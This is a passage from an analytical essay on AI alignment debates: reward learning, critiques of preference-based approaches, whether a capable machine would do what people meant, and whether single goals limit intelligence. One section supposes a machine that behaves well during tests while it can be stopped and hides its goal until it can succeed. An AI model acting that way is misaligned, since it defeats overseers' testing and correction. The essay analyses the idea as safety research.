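Most people would pick the first explanation at once, but a machine could not work out whether the beginner wanted to win or lose by looking for the simplest explanation. Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the data equally well (a principle known as Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe it. By that measure, the explanations in the last three rows are very simple, because any explanation has to contain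 enough information to reproduce the moves, and these three contain hardly anything else. The second row is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the goal and the planner turns either one into the other.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent one in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones, and they call this a conjecture. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation must specify exactly how biased people are. In one study, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what those people really wanted would have to include the size of the effect for each product.

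Getting the reward function wrong could lead to very bad results. If the machine has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever it does, its result will fall short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall, as measured by at least one of the candidate functions.

People read one another's wishes fairly well and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that observation alone cannot supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. The result therefore leaves open that machines could learn what we want, but somebody has to decide first which assumptions to build in.

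Listening to people as well as watching them does not avoid the problem, because talking is behaviour too. The machine would have to assume that people mostly know what they want and say so, and the experiment with the swapped photographs gives some reason to doubt this. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that, of the brain's several systems for valuing things, perhaps the one that handles deliberate planning contains a consistent utility function that the others obscure, and that neuroscience might one day find it. But they favour that system because it is the one we would endorse on reflection, which is again a normative assumption.

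### What preferences leave out

The most common assumption in practice is that people are "noisily rational", usually choosing what they prefer but sometimes slipping at random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

U is the person's utility function, E is the expected value, as before, and β measures how rational the person is. If β is 0, the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows, they become almost certain to choose the best option.

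Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. That fits a utility of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, with β at 1. It fits equally well if tea is worth 2 and β is 0.5. If β could be negative, it would also fit a utility of −1 for tea with β at −1, which describes a person who dislikes tea and tends to choose what she dislikes. The modeller can sensibly exclude this last case by requiring β to be positive, but the data don't establish that requirement.

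Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human mistakes are not random noise. For example, people respond differently to the same choice when its wording changes, and they often settle for the first option that is good enough. Researchers could add known biases to the model one by one, but any they missed would lead the machine to wrong conclusions about what people want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise the broader "preferentist" approach to alignment, which is the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. This approach assumes that preferences adequately represent values and that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as kindness or fairness, and that a ranking of options omits those reasons. If a machine has only a record that a woman preferred visiting her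 aunt to going to a concert, it cannot infer whether she was being kind or hoped for an inheritance, and these motives would lead her to act differently later.

Some values may also not be comparable on a single scale. For example, a person may be unable to decide between a career in music and one in medicine. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary in medicine should settle the matter, but often it does not. A utility function cannot represent this state of mind, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives that can represent it, including utilities with several components and rankings that leave some options uncompared.

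"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" accepts that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For a general assistant, it proposes that the system follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards. This avoids having to find one utility function for a whole person, let alone for humanity. But someone still has to convey to the machine what a good assistant is, and that is no easier to define precisely than "kind" or "fair".

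Much of the field still seems to rely on preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Their sample may exaggerate this, because they chose from papers that cite one of four influential works, three of which name human preferences or human feedback in their titles.

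### Where the critique leads

Even if the critics are right that nobody can write down an objective that captures what people want, this doesn't undermine Russell's argument, which already assumes that people will get the objective wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm likewise argue that human values are complex in order to show that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Heylighen starts from much the same premise, and even cites their paper in support, but concludes that the danger is unrealistic.

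The complexity of value can support opposite conclusions, depending on what machines will be like. Muehlhauser and Helm say in a footnote that they have in mind a future machine with a utility function that assigns values to states of affairs. If machines are like this, the danger grows with the difficulty of writing the right function. A critic who uses the same premise to argue against the worry must also claim that machines will not be driven by objectives of this sort.

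Showing that the right objective is impossible to write is not enough, because people can easily write a wrong one, such as maximising clicks. Heylighen himself describes how universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish get more papers, many of them redundant or premature. People used publication counts because they were easy to measure, even though nobody believed they captured the whole value of science.

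The result of Abel and colleagues also seems to make the worry a little worse. A designer who wants a consistent referee but can use only Markov rewards must still choose a reward function. If every decision earns the same reward, the machine has no reason to be consistent. If strict decisions earn more, the machine will be strict with both teams, but the designer has ruled out a lenient style that was also acceptable. Greater intelligence would not help the machine recover the missing condition, because the rewards do not contain it.

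Critics have better ways to defend the further claim. They can argue that a machine governed by a single utility function could not cope with the real world, or point out that developers now convey values by other means.

### Teaching by example and by document

Developers of large language models (LLMs), today's best-known AI systems, do not try to write out a utility function for good behaviour. An LLM first learns to predict the next words in an enormous amount of human writing. Heylighen argues that it picks up human values in the process, since authors mostly write what their readers will find acceptable.

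Developers then usually train the model further on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which answers they prefer. Developers fit a reward function to these preferences and adjust the model so that its answers score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the preferences without a separate reward function. Smart and colleagues note that other AI models increasingly judge the answers in place of people.

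So training still has an objective, but developers build it from examples. They can do this even though people cannot list their criteria, because people can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to say why. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised remains, however. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, for instance, developers must decide whether the raters value confidence or are making a mistake, and they cannot tell which from the comparisons alone.

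A system trained on examples can also learn the wrong lesson. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story from Dreyfus and Dreyfus about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well on the original set of photographs, including some it had not seen in training, but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Muehlhauser and Helm take such cases to show that a goal system must be explicit to be safe, but they also think that human values are too complex for anyone to specify directly. They suggest having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, although they admit that nobody yet knows how to do this.

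Turing foresaw another weakness of teaching by reward, which is that it conveys little information. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, but he thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. If a pupil learns from nothing else, each reward or punishment gives it at most one bit of information, so a thousand of them convey no more than 125 characters of text stored at eight bits each. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Turing therefore also wanted an "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give the machine instructions in a language.

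Developers can now give a model written guidance. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has published a long document it calls a constitution, and Heylighen cites the 2026 version as an example of giving a model ethical rules to take into account. Written guidance can include reasons, which a list of comparisons cannot, and anyone can read it and disagree with it. But it is not an objective in Russell's sense, because it does not assign a number to each outcome.

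*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises both the preferentist approach and this one, which it calls "values-as-text". It objects that unstructured text gives no definite account of what human values are or how they fit together. A document that asks for both honesty and kindness, for example, may not settle what to do when they conflict. Turing's example of a traffic light showing red and green together raises the same problem. A longer document can deal with more of these conflicts, but by Turing's argument it will never cover them all, so the system has to use judgement for the rest.

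It is also hard for outsiders to tell how well the method works. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives based on the company's claim that its constitutional method aligns them with human values, although nobody had evaluated the method independently. A published document shows what its writers wanted, but how far a model follows it depends on the training, and a model that could explain every sentence correctly might still not act accordingly.

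## Whether a machine that understands what people meant would do it

Many people who hear the story of King Midas retold about a machine conclude that the machine must be stupid. It can outwit everyone on Earth, yet it doesn't realise that a man who asks for gold still needs to eat. They think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what he meant, so the disaster would never happen.

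Critics who raise this objection accept that people will word their instructions badly, but expect the machine to make up for it. They often direct it at a story in which a machine programmed to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) recounts an earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined a system that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling people and later fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

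### A machine that knows it may be wrong

Loosemore, an AI researcher, tries to turn Hibbard's complaint into a proper argument. He describes a type of machine, "Canonical Logical AI", that stores facts as statements with clear meanings, reasons from them by rules and picks the action with the highest expected utility. He thinks that people who tell the dopamine story also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine acts on whatever its reasoning concludes and no later evidence makes it doubt that reasoning.

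But a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning could fail because some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it sometimes has to cut a search short, which can change the answer. Suppose its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan conflicts with what they intended and must come from a design error. The machine has good reason to believe them. If it carries out the plan anyway, it acts as though it could not be wrong while knowing that it can, and Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction.

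Loosemore expects the machine to notice the problem and redesign itself. In the new design, which he calls swarm relaxation, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a system would judge a plan against its whole context, including the programmers' protests, and no single statement of a goal could override the rest. He points out that nobody has built a logical AI with anything like human general ability, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people are all swarm relaxation systems.

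The comparison gives some reason to doubt that general intelligence will come from explicit logic. It gives much less reason to expect the redesigned machine to be safe, because people often know exactly what someone else wants and do something different, as a burglar does when he breaks into a locked house.

Loosemore also proposes "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar, but he worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why the machine would do this without first asking permission. He accuses Yudkowsky of quietly assuming that efficiency outranks everything else, when a designer could rank it lower.

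The two sides seem to have different rules in mind. Rewiring the programmers would follow a rule to maximise satisfaction, but it would break a rule to get the programmers' approval before acting. Loosemore is right that requiring prior approval would block the plan, but a designer still has to write that requirement and make the machine obey it, even if the machine understands its programmers.

### What counts as intelligence

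In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls stories of AI disaster self-refuting. They require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people said. Pinker holds that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of working out what a speaker means from the context. He says that only in a television comedy would a robot told to kill the light pull out a pistol and shoot it. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints, he applies the term "artificially stupid" to a machine that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal.

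But earlier in the *Popular Science* article he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", since being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is answering people who expect an intelligent machine to crave power. A designed machine, he says, could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If intelligence does not produce a desire for power, it is hard to see why it should produce a desire to do what the speaker meant.

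Perhaps Pinker means that intelligence includes skill at balancing goals but not the goals themselves. In one story he mocks, a machine that has to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town to do it. If the machine's goals also included the townspeople's safety, skill at balancing goals would lead it to let the level rise a little. But if its only goal is the water level, it has nothing to balance, so that skill would not protect the town.

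David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar complaint in his 2019 *Nature* review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. One of Russell's examples is a geoengineering robot that asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Leslie struggled to find any intelligence in examples like this, and he blamed Russell's definition, which reduces intelligence to choosing actions that achieve one's objectives. The review aggregator Book Marks quotes him calling the book's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" but also praising its emphasis on ethics.

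Most people would agree that the robot is not wise, but it would still suffocate them if they called it "competent" instead of "intelligent". To show that nobody could build such a robot, Leslie would need to show that a machine cannot plan on that scale without also having whatever he thinks this one lacks.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell comes closer to arguing this in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). She discusses Russell's example of a climate control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of people. She replies that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, whose emotions, desires and sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest. On her view, general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, which would temper a machine's pursuit of its objectives.

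She suspects that even a computer's ordinary strengths might not survive in a thinking machine. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered, "perhaps not." Our neurons do elaborate calculations, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its own circuits. (It could still use a calculator, as we do.)

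Mitchell goes further in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), where she writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a superintelligence that has no goals of its own until people insert them. That is a reasonable warning against taking such a machine for granted, but these sciences mostly study evolved brains. They can show that intelligence and values are bound together in people without settling whether they must be in a machine. Mitchell was more cautious in 2019, when she said "I can't prove it" of her view that general intelligence cannot be isolated from our apparent shortcomings.

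### Knowing and caring

Defenders of the worry have one main reply to all these critics, summarized in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." What people meant by an instruction is a fact about the world, and a clever machine will learn it just as it learns the boiling point of water. But a belief affects what an agent does only in combination with a goal. If the machine's goal does not refer to what people meant, then knowing what they meant gives it no reason to do it.

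*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion in which Loosemore took part, applies the reply to his argument. The opening contribution agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky believes it. The machine in the dopamine story could be quite humble about its own reasoning. It would listen to the protests, believe them and conclude that its programmers now consider its goal a mistake. Then it would go ahead, because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want. (Loosemore answers that Omohundro, at the workshop where he presented the paper, readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the machines they were discussing.)

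Another contributor suggests that "goal infallibility" would be a better name for what bothers Loosemore. The machine can doubt any belief about how to achieve its goal, but it cannot discover that the goal itself is false. A comment on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of Loosemore's paper, gives an example. Programmers write code, B001, that is supposed to capture benevolence, then realise they would have preferred B002. The machine may realise this too, but it would still use B001 to judge whether to switch.

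This seems to me the point at which Loosemore's original argument breaks down.

His list of what the machine would know about itself covers only its beliefs and reasoning, and nothing on it gives the machine a reason to prefer B002.

An obvious response is to make the machine care, by programming it to do what we mean. Mitchell learned to program on a computer with a command called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which guessed what she had intended by a faulty command and was right surprisingly often. Defenders of the worry accept that a machine could have such a goal, but argue that people would have to install it at the start, when the system is much too simple to understand it. The programmers would have to define "what we mean" in code, and they could get that wrong too. By the time the machine understood the mistake, it would already have a goal and a reason to keep it.

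The concern about timing has held up less well than the rest of the reply. By the time developers start shaping a large language model's conduct, it already understands much of what people mean, so nobody has to define every word in code. Experiments are needed to find out whether training makes a model act on that understanding.

### An instruction to make people happy

Suppose programmers tell a machine to make people happy. The machine could end up with any of the goals below. The first two come from the discussion of Loosemore's doctrine.

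| The machine's goal | What it does when everyone objects to the drip | What could change its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Make people's brain chemistry match a sample taken from happy people | Treats the objections as an obstacle | Evidence that another plan would match the sample better |
| Do whatever the programmers say will make people happy | Stops if the programmers tell it to | Evidence that it misunderstood the programmers, but no appeal from anyone else |
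| Do what people meant by the instruction | Drops the drip | Evidence about what people meant |

All three machines can have exactly the same beliefs. Suppose each is 99% sure that people meant things like better medicine and more company, and sees a 1% chance that they meant the drip. If a machine's goal is to do what people meant, and success counts as 1, medicine and company are worth 0.99 and the drip 0.01, so it chooses medicine and company. If its goal is to match the sample, and medicine and company score 70 while the drip scores 100, it chooses the drip, since the calculation uses only those scores and not its belief about what people meant.

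Understanding people still helps the brain-chemistry machine, because it can predict that they will resist. If resistance would stop the drip half the time, and a failed attempt scores nothing, the drip's expected score is only 50. The machine will then provide medicine and company until the drip's chance of success rises above 70%. It might raise that chance by hiding its goal. A better understanding of people would therefore make this machine behave well while it was weak, but could make it harder to stop later.

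This is a problem for Pinker's point about testing, because the machine may provide only medicine and company during tests as long as people can stop it. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example raises a similar problem without deceit. A system that cannot yet make microscopic faces may best meet its objective by making real people smile, so it appears to work during development.

Pinker argues more broadly, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), that engineers develop technology in small steps, test it and keep adjusting it. Rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, which is good evidence that societies can make dangerous technology safer. But, as Pinker says, engineers and governments did this by learning from accident statistics. They could not learn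 this way from a machine that nobody could correct after its first serious accident.

### Whether such a machine would fail at other tasks

Loosemore rejects the reply about knowing and caring because he thinks it changes the story. In the story, the machine sincerely tries to make people happy, in the ordinary sense of the word, but uses the drip despite overwhelming evidence that it will not make them happy. In his view, a critic who says that "happy" means whatever the code specifies has assumed what is in dispute.

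A contributor to the online discussion noticed that the two sides have different ideas of what a goal is. Loosemore's opponents think a goal includes all the detail in the code, perhaps a petabyte of it, while Loosemore thinks it is more like a short sentence whose details the machine has to fill in with people's help. If the goal works like a sentence, a machine that chose the drip would be making a mistake by its own standards, and a cleverer machine should make fewer such mistakes. If the code already fixes every detail, the machine would not be making a mistake. Which description fits depends on how people build the machine, so general reflection on intelligence cannot settle the dispute.

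Loosemore has another argument that does not depend on the meaning of "goal". He argues that a machine that ignores such a glaring inconsistency over the drip probably behaved this way throughout its "childhood", in which case it could never have become superintelligent. In the discussion he concedes that some planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the stories, but they do not worry him, because he thinks machines that used them would behave incoherently all the time and never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

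This argument works against a machine that is careless with evidence. A machine that sticks to a wrong estimate of the strength of steel will build bridges that fall down, and one that takes every small request literally will fail at ordinary tasks. But a machine with the wrong final goal can be careful about everything and build sound bridges. It can check its instrumental goals against its final goal, but it has no higher goal against which to check the final goal itself. So its success at other tasks is evidence that its beliefs and instrumental goals are in good order, but much weaker evidence about its final goal.

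Loosemore considers the distinction between final and instrumental goals fairly artificial. He suggests that designers could make friendliness an instrumental goal under a long, deliberately vague final goal that includes a warning against going to extremes. Another contributor objected that this comes close to telling the machine to "do it right", which the designers would still have to define. Loosemore prefers to give no goal special status and to keep the machine on course with a large number of constraints. This is a more serious challenge to the worry, because such a machine would lack the single final goal on which the reply depends. Heylighen, too, doubts that a machine with one overriding goal could be intelligent.

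### Goals that nobody inserted

Mitchell also objects to an assumption behind the worry, that people could insert any goal they liked into a generally intelligent machine. She expects the machine's goals to develop, as ours do, through a social and cultural upbringing.

Some defenders of the worry reply that they do not assume people can insert a goal into such a machine. They agree that nobody knows how to do this, and they count it as a further danger, because it means people cannot deliberately give the machine the right goal either. The key-collecting agent, for example, already had a goal that nobody chose.

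Much therefore depends on how an upbringing would affect a machine. Children inherit needs and feelings, yet similar upbringings still produce both kind and cruel adults. A swindler often has excellent social judgement and uses it to choose whom to cheat. Mitchell could fairly answer that even a swindler has friends, appetites and some sense of proportion, and would not want to turn the world into paperclips. This supports her view that the minds we know have many values, but it does not show that a machine would acquire the same values by living among us.

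### How much each version proves

A consistent description of a literal-minded superintelligence is enough to refute the claim that one is impossible. The description of the brain-chemistry machine seems consistent if "superintelligence" means exceptional skill at prediction and planning. But this does not show that anyone could build the machine, or that ordinary training would be likely to produce it. The objections are more persuasive as reasons to think such a machine is unlikely, and each objection needs different evidence.

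| Objection | What it shows if its premises are true | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loosemore: the machine would contradict itself | Impossible, but only if the machine's goal is to do what people meant | That capable machines will have goals of this kind |
| Loosemore: the machine would fail at other tasks | Unlikely to become dangerous | That systems with badly wrong final goals are also worse at unrelated tasks |
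| Pinker: balancing goals and interpreting speakers are part of intelligence | Impossible by definition, if intelligence also includes acting on what speakers meant | That planning skill brings concern for things people left unsaid |
| Pinker: engineers would test the machine first | Unlikely that anyone would put it in control | That tests can reveal what a machine would do once nobody could stop it |
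| Leslie: the ocean robot shows no intelligence | Impossible by definition, though a competent planner could still do the damage | That planning on such a scale requires the quality he finds missing |
| Mitchell: general intelligence cannot do without values and common sense | Impossible if this holds for every machine, but unlikely on the evidence she gives | That machines lose general ability when they lack humane values |

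Mitchell's claim may be the easiest to test. Researchers could train similar systems with and without material that conveys human values, and compare their general ability. If the systems without it were consistently less capable, that would support her view. The researchers would also have to check that the missing values caused the difference, since removing so much human writing would also remove a lot of ordinary knowledge.

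## Whether a single overriding goal makes an agent too rigid to be intelligent

Heylighen thinks nobody could build the literal-minded machine of the stories, which plans brilliantly in service of one final goal, because serving one goal so strictly would ruin its planning. He argues from the limits of computation. Mitchell, arguing from human psychology, also doubts that an agent can be intelligent without having many values. If Heylighen is right, a paperclip maximiser would not be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

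### Too many possible futures

Heylighen starts his argument by counting possible courses of action. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers to a question. Outside games and texts, he sees no limit to what could happen next. An agent that tried to examine every possible course of action would never act.

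Living things cope by ignoring almost everything. Heylighen describes internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. He calls them "vicarious selectors", a term he borrows from Donald Campbell, who studied knowledge as a product of evolution. An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to work out what would happen if it swallowed it. People have a huge number of these selectors, including tastes, fears, learned associations and social norms, and no formula combines them. They often conflict, as when a twig cracks nearby and fear overrules hunger. Heylighen considers this an advantage, because each selector keeps the others from going to extremes.

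Heylighen argues that an agent that judges every possible step by its effect on the number of paperclips lacks the filter that made the problem manageable. To remove every obstacle to its plan, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and then how the remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal to stop termites, for example, introduces rust, and replacing the metal with concrete introduces concrete rot. He concludes that an agent cannot have both a rigid goal that determines all its decisions and an intelligence flexible enough for a complex world.

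### The frame problem and relevance

Heylighen calls this difficulty the frame problem, a term that began with a narrower meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces it to work on logic in 1969. Suppose a program contains the rules that painting a box changes its colour and that moving a box changes its position. It can't deduce that a blue box stays blue when someone moves it, unless a programmer adds that fact. With 100 actions and 100 properties, the programmer would have to add nearly 10,000 such facts. Logicians have more or less solved this version by formalising the rule that things stay as they are unless evidence shows otherwise.

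Philosophers took up a wider version of the frame problem, and it remains open. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. Checking every belief would take far too long, but the robot can't check only the relevant ones unless it knows which they are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

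The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke treats relevance as central to intelligence. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, the source of the chess count, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue that explaining how minds pick out what is relevant is a problem throughout cognitive science. As Heylighen uses the idea, what matters to an intelligent agent already affects what it notices, so the agent doesn't first build a neutral picture of the world and then ask what matters in it.

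*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Vervaeke co-wrote, goes further and claims in its subtitle that cognition is "fundamentally not computational". Heylighen can hardly go that far, because he thinks large language models, which are computer programs, are good at focusing on what is relevant.

None of this yet shows that an agent needs many values. A single goal can help to pick out what is relevant, because relevance depends partly on the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the same robot, which can now fill the cup, a fact that matters if it is making tea, and has left the shelf bare, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Extra values also do not shorten the list of possible futures. An agent that checked every sequence of chess moves against 24 criteria would do 24 times as much work as one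 that used a single criterion. Animals cope because they can rule out most options without examining them, and whether an agent with one goal could learn to do that is a separate question.

### What the physical limits rule out

Heylighen argues that faster computers won't help, relying on Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things). Ashby used a limit proposed by the mathematician Hans Bremermann, who conjectured that no system can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. Bremermann calculated in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that an Earth-sized computer running for the age of the Earth could process no more than about 10^93 bits.

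Chess falls within this limit. Writing down a sequence of 60 moves takes about 300 bits, so writing down all 4 × 10^88 sequences would take about 10^91 bits. Heylighen calls the task "absolutely uncomputable", which is true in practice but not by Bremermann's figure. The 10^2000 possible answers are far beyond the limit.

But the comparison assumes that the computer examines the options one at a time, and choosing an option can take much less work. Twenty yes-or-no questions, each halving the field, will pick out one thing from about a million, and about 6,600 will pick out one answer from 10^2000. Ashby recognized this in a 1965 summary, indexed in his journal under *Bremermann's limit*, where he treated a selection as physically impossible only when there are more than 10^(10^47) options. Whenever a language model writes 500 words, it selects one of the 10^2000 answers by choosing one word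 at a time.

So an exhaustive search is physically impossible, but a method that discards many options at once is not. Such a method depends on asking good questions, though, and knowing which questions to ask is again the problem of relevance.

Heylighen also takes from Ashby the idea that achieving a goal usually means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, rather than maximizing one number. A gardener, for example, wants to avoid both drought and flood. This describes many human goals well, but keeping all the variables within their limits could itself be an agent's one final goal. Ashby's point therefore doesn't settle whether a single goal can govern an intelligent agent.

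### How AlphaZero avoids the enumeration

Chess, Heylighen's own example, provides a test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its only measure of success was the result of each game, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

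AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates how the game will end. Before choosing a move, the program simulates possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, with some preference for moves it has rarely tried, so it never examines most of the possible sequences.

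At first the network's estimates and move probabilities are random. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured. Suppose the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the adjustment raises the estimate. If similar positions lead to six wins, three draws and one loss in every ten games, the estimate should settle near (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. The network thus learns to evaluate positions throughout the game from a score given only at the end.

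AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. At a minute per move, AlphaZero examined roughly 5 million positions before each move, a negligible fraction of what Heylighen says a player would have to consider.

Stockfish scored positions on features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety, and added up the weighted scores. This was enough to beat any human at chess, although Heylighen doubts that a shopper could sensibly treat a list of criteria the same way. AlphaZero did better without any human-chosen features.

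### The result and the steps

A goal can serve as the final standard for whether a whole course of action succeeded, and as the guide an agent consults at each step. AlphaZero's final standard is the result of the game, while its guide is a set of learned judgements about moves and positions, which it can apply without following any line of play to the end.

Heylighen's argument is strong against using a final goal directly as the guide. Nobody can choose an opening move in chess by working out every game that might follow. He recognises that an agent needs something between the final goal and the individual step. He discusses hill-climbing, a method that repeatedly moves to whichever neighbouring option looks best, and notes that it needs a value system that can judge whether a single step goes in the right direction.

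I think he is wrong to add that an agent with one utility function would face the frame problem because it would ignore any selectors independent of that function. Apart from a built-in preference for neglected moves, AlphaZero's judgements all come from the rules and the final score, so they are not independent of its utility function. They still save it from having to enumerate every possibility.

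His own account of evolution is similar. Natural selection applied one standard, fitness, and produced an enormous variety of selectors. But people pursue food, status and company with little thought for their fitness, much as the key-collecting agent ignored the chests.

### From chess to an open world

AlphaZero had advantages that an agent in the wider world would lack. It was given the rules of chess, so it could simulate exactly what each move would do. Every game had a definite result. Because it played against itself, it won about as often as it lost even as a beginner, and so had something to learn from. It could also train on nearly 3 billion positions, counting repeats, in 700,000 rounds of 4,096 positions each.

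An agent running a business might wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and it couldn't go back and try the other option. New products and laws would keep changing what it had to consider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of classical AI made much the same point about earlier successes in chess, where programmers know in advance everything that could be relevant.

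*Learning to Play* (2026) says AlphaZero was the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong, because it mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and all three games have exact rules. AlphaZero therefore shows that an agent with a single standard of success can avoid the combinatorial explosion, but not that an agent could learn what is relevant in the open world from final results alone.

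An agent may also be able to learn a sense of relevance from human writing, as Heylighen says language models do, along with human values. Developers could then train such a model further towards one goal. He expects that forcing a utility function on it would narrow its thinking and make it less creative, even at achieving that goal. That seems possible, but it is a prediction about the effects of a kind of training, and the chess count doesn't establish it.

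### Robots rewarded for doing something new

Experimental evidence suggests that measuring every step against a goal can prevent an agent from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction.

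They tested this idea with simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of a target point, and a small neural network controlled its movements. An evolutionary program created variations on the networks and kept the higher-scoring ones as parents for more. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring a robot:

- by how close it finished to the target, in a straight line;
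- by how far its finishing point was from the places where other robots had finished, which they called novelty search;
- at random.

All other settings were the same. The mazes had dead ends that led close to the target, and the hard maze required robots to move well away from it before they could reach it. These are the numbers of runs that produced a successful robot:

| Maze | Rewarded for nearness | Rewarded for novelty | Scored at random |
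|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as a search that rewarded nearness to the target, 18,274 on average against 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding nearness worked no better than chance, because the search kept favouring robots stuck in dead ends near the target. Novelty search eventually ran out of new places inside the dead ends and moved on to other parts of the maze. Lehman and Stanley also report that novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved for walking, so the effect isn't limited to mazes.

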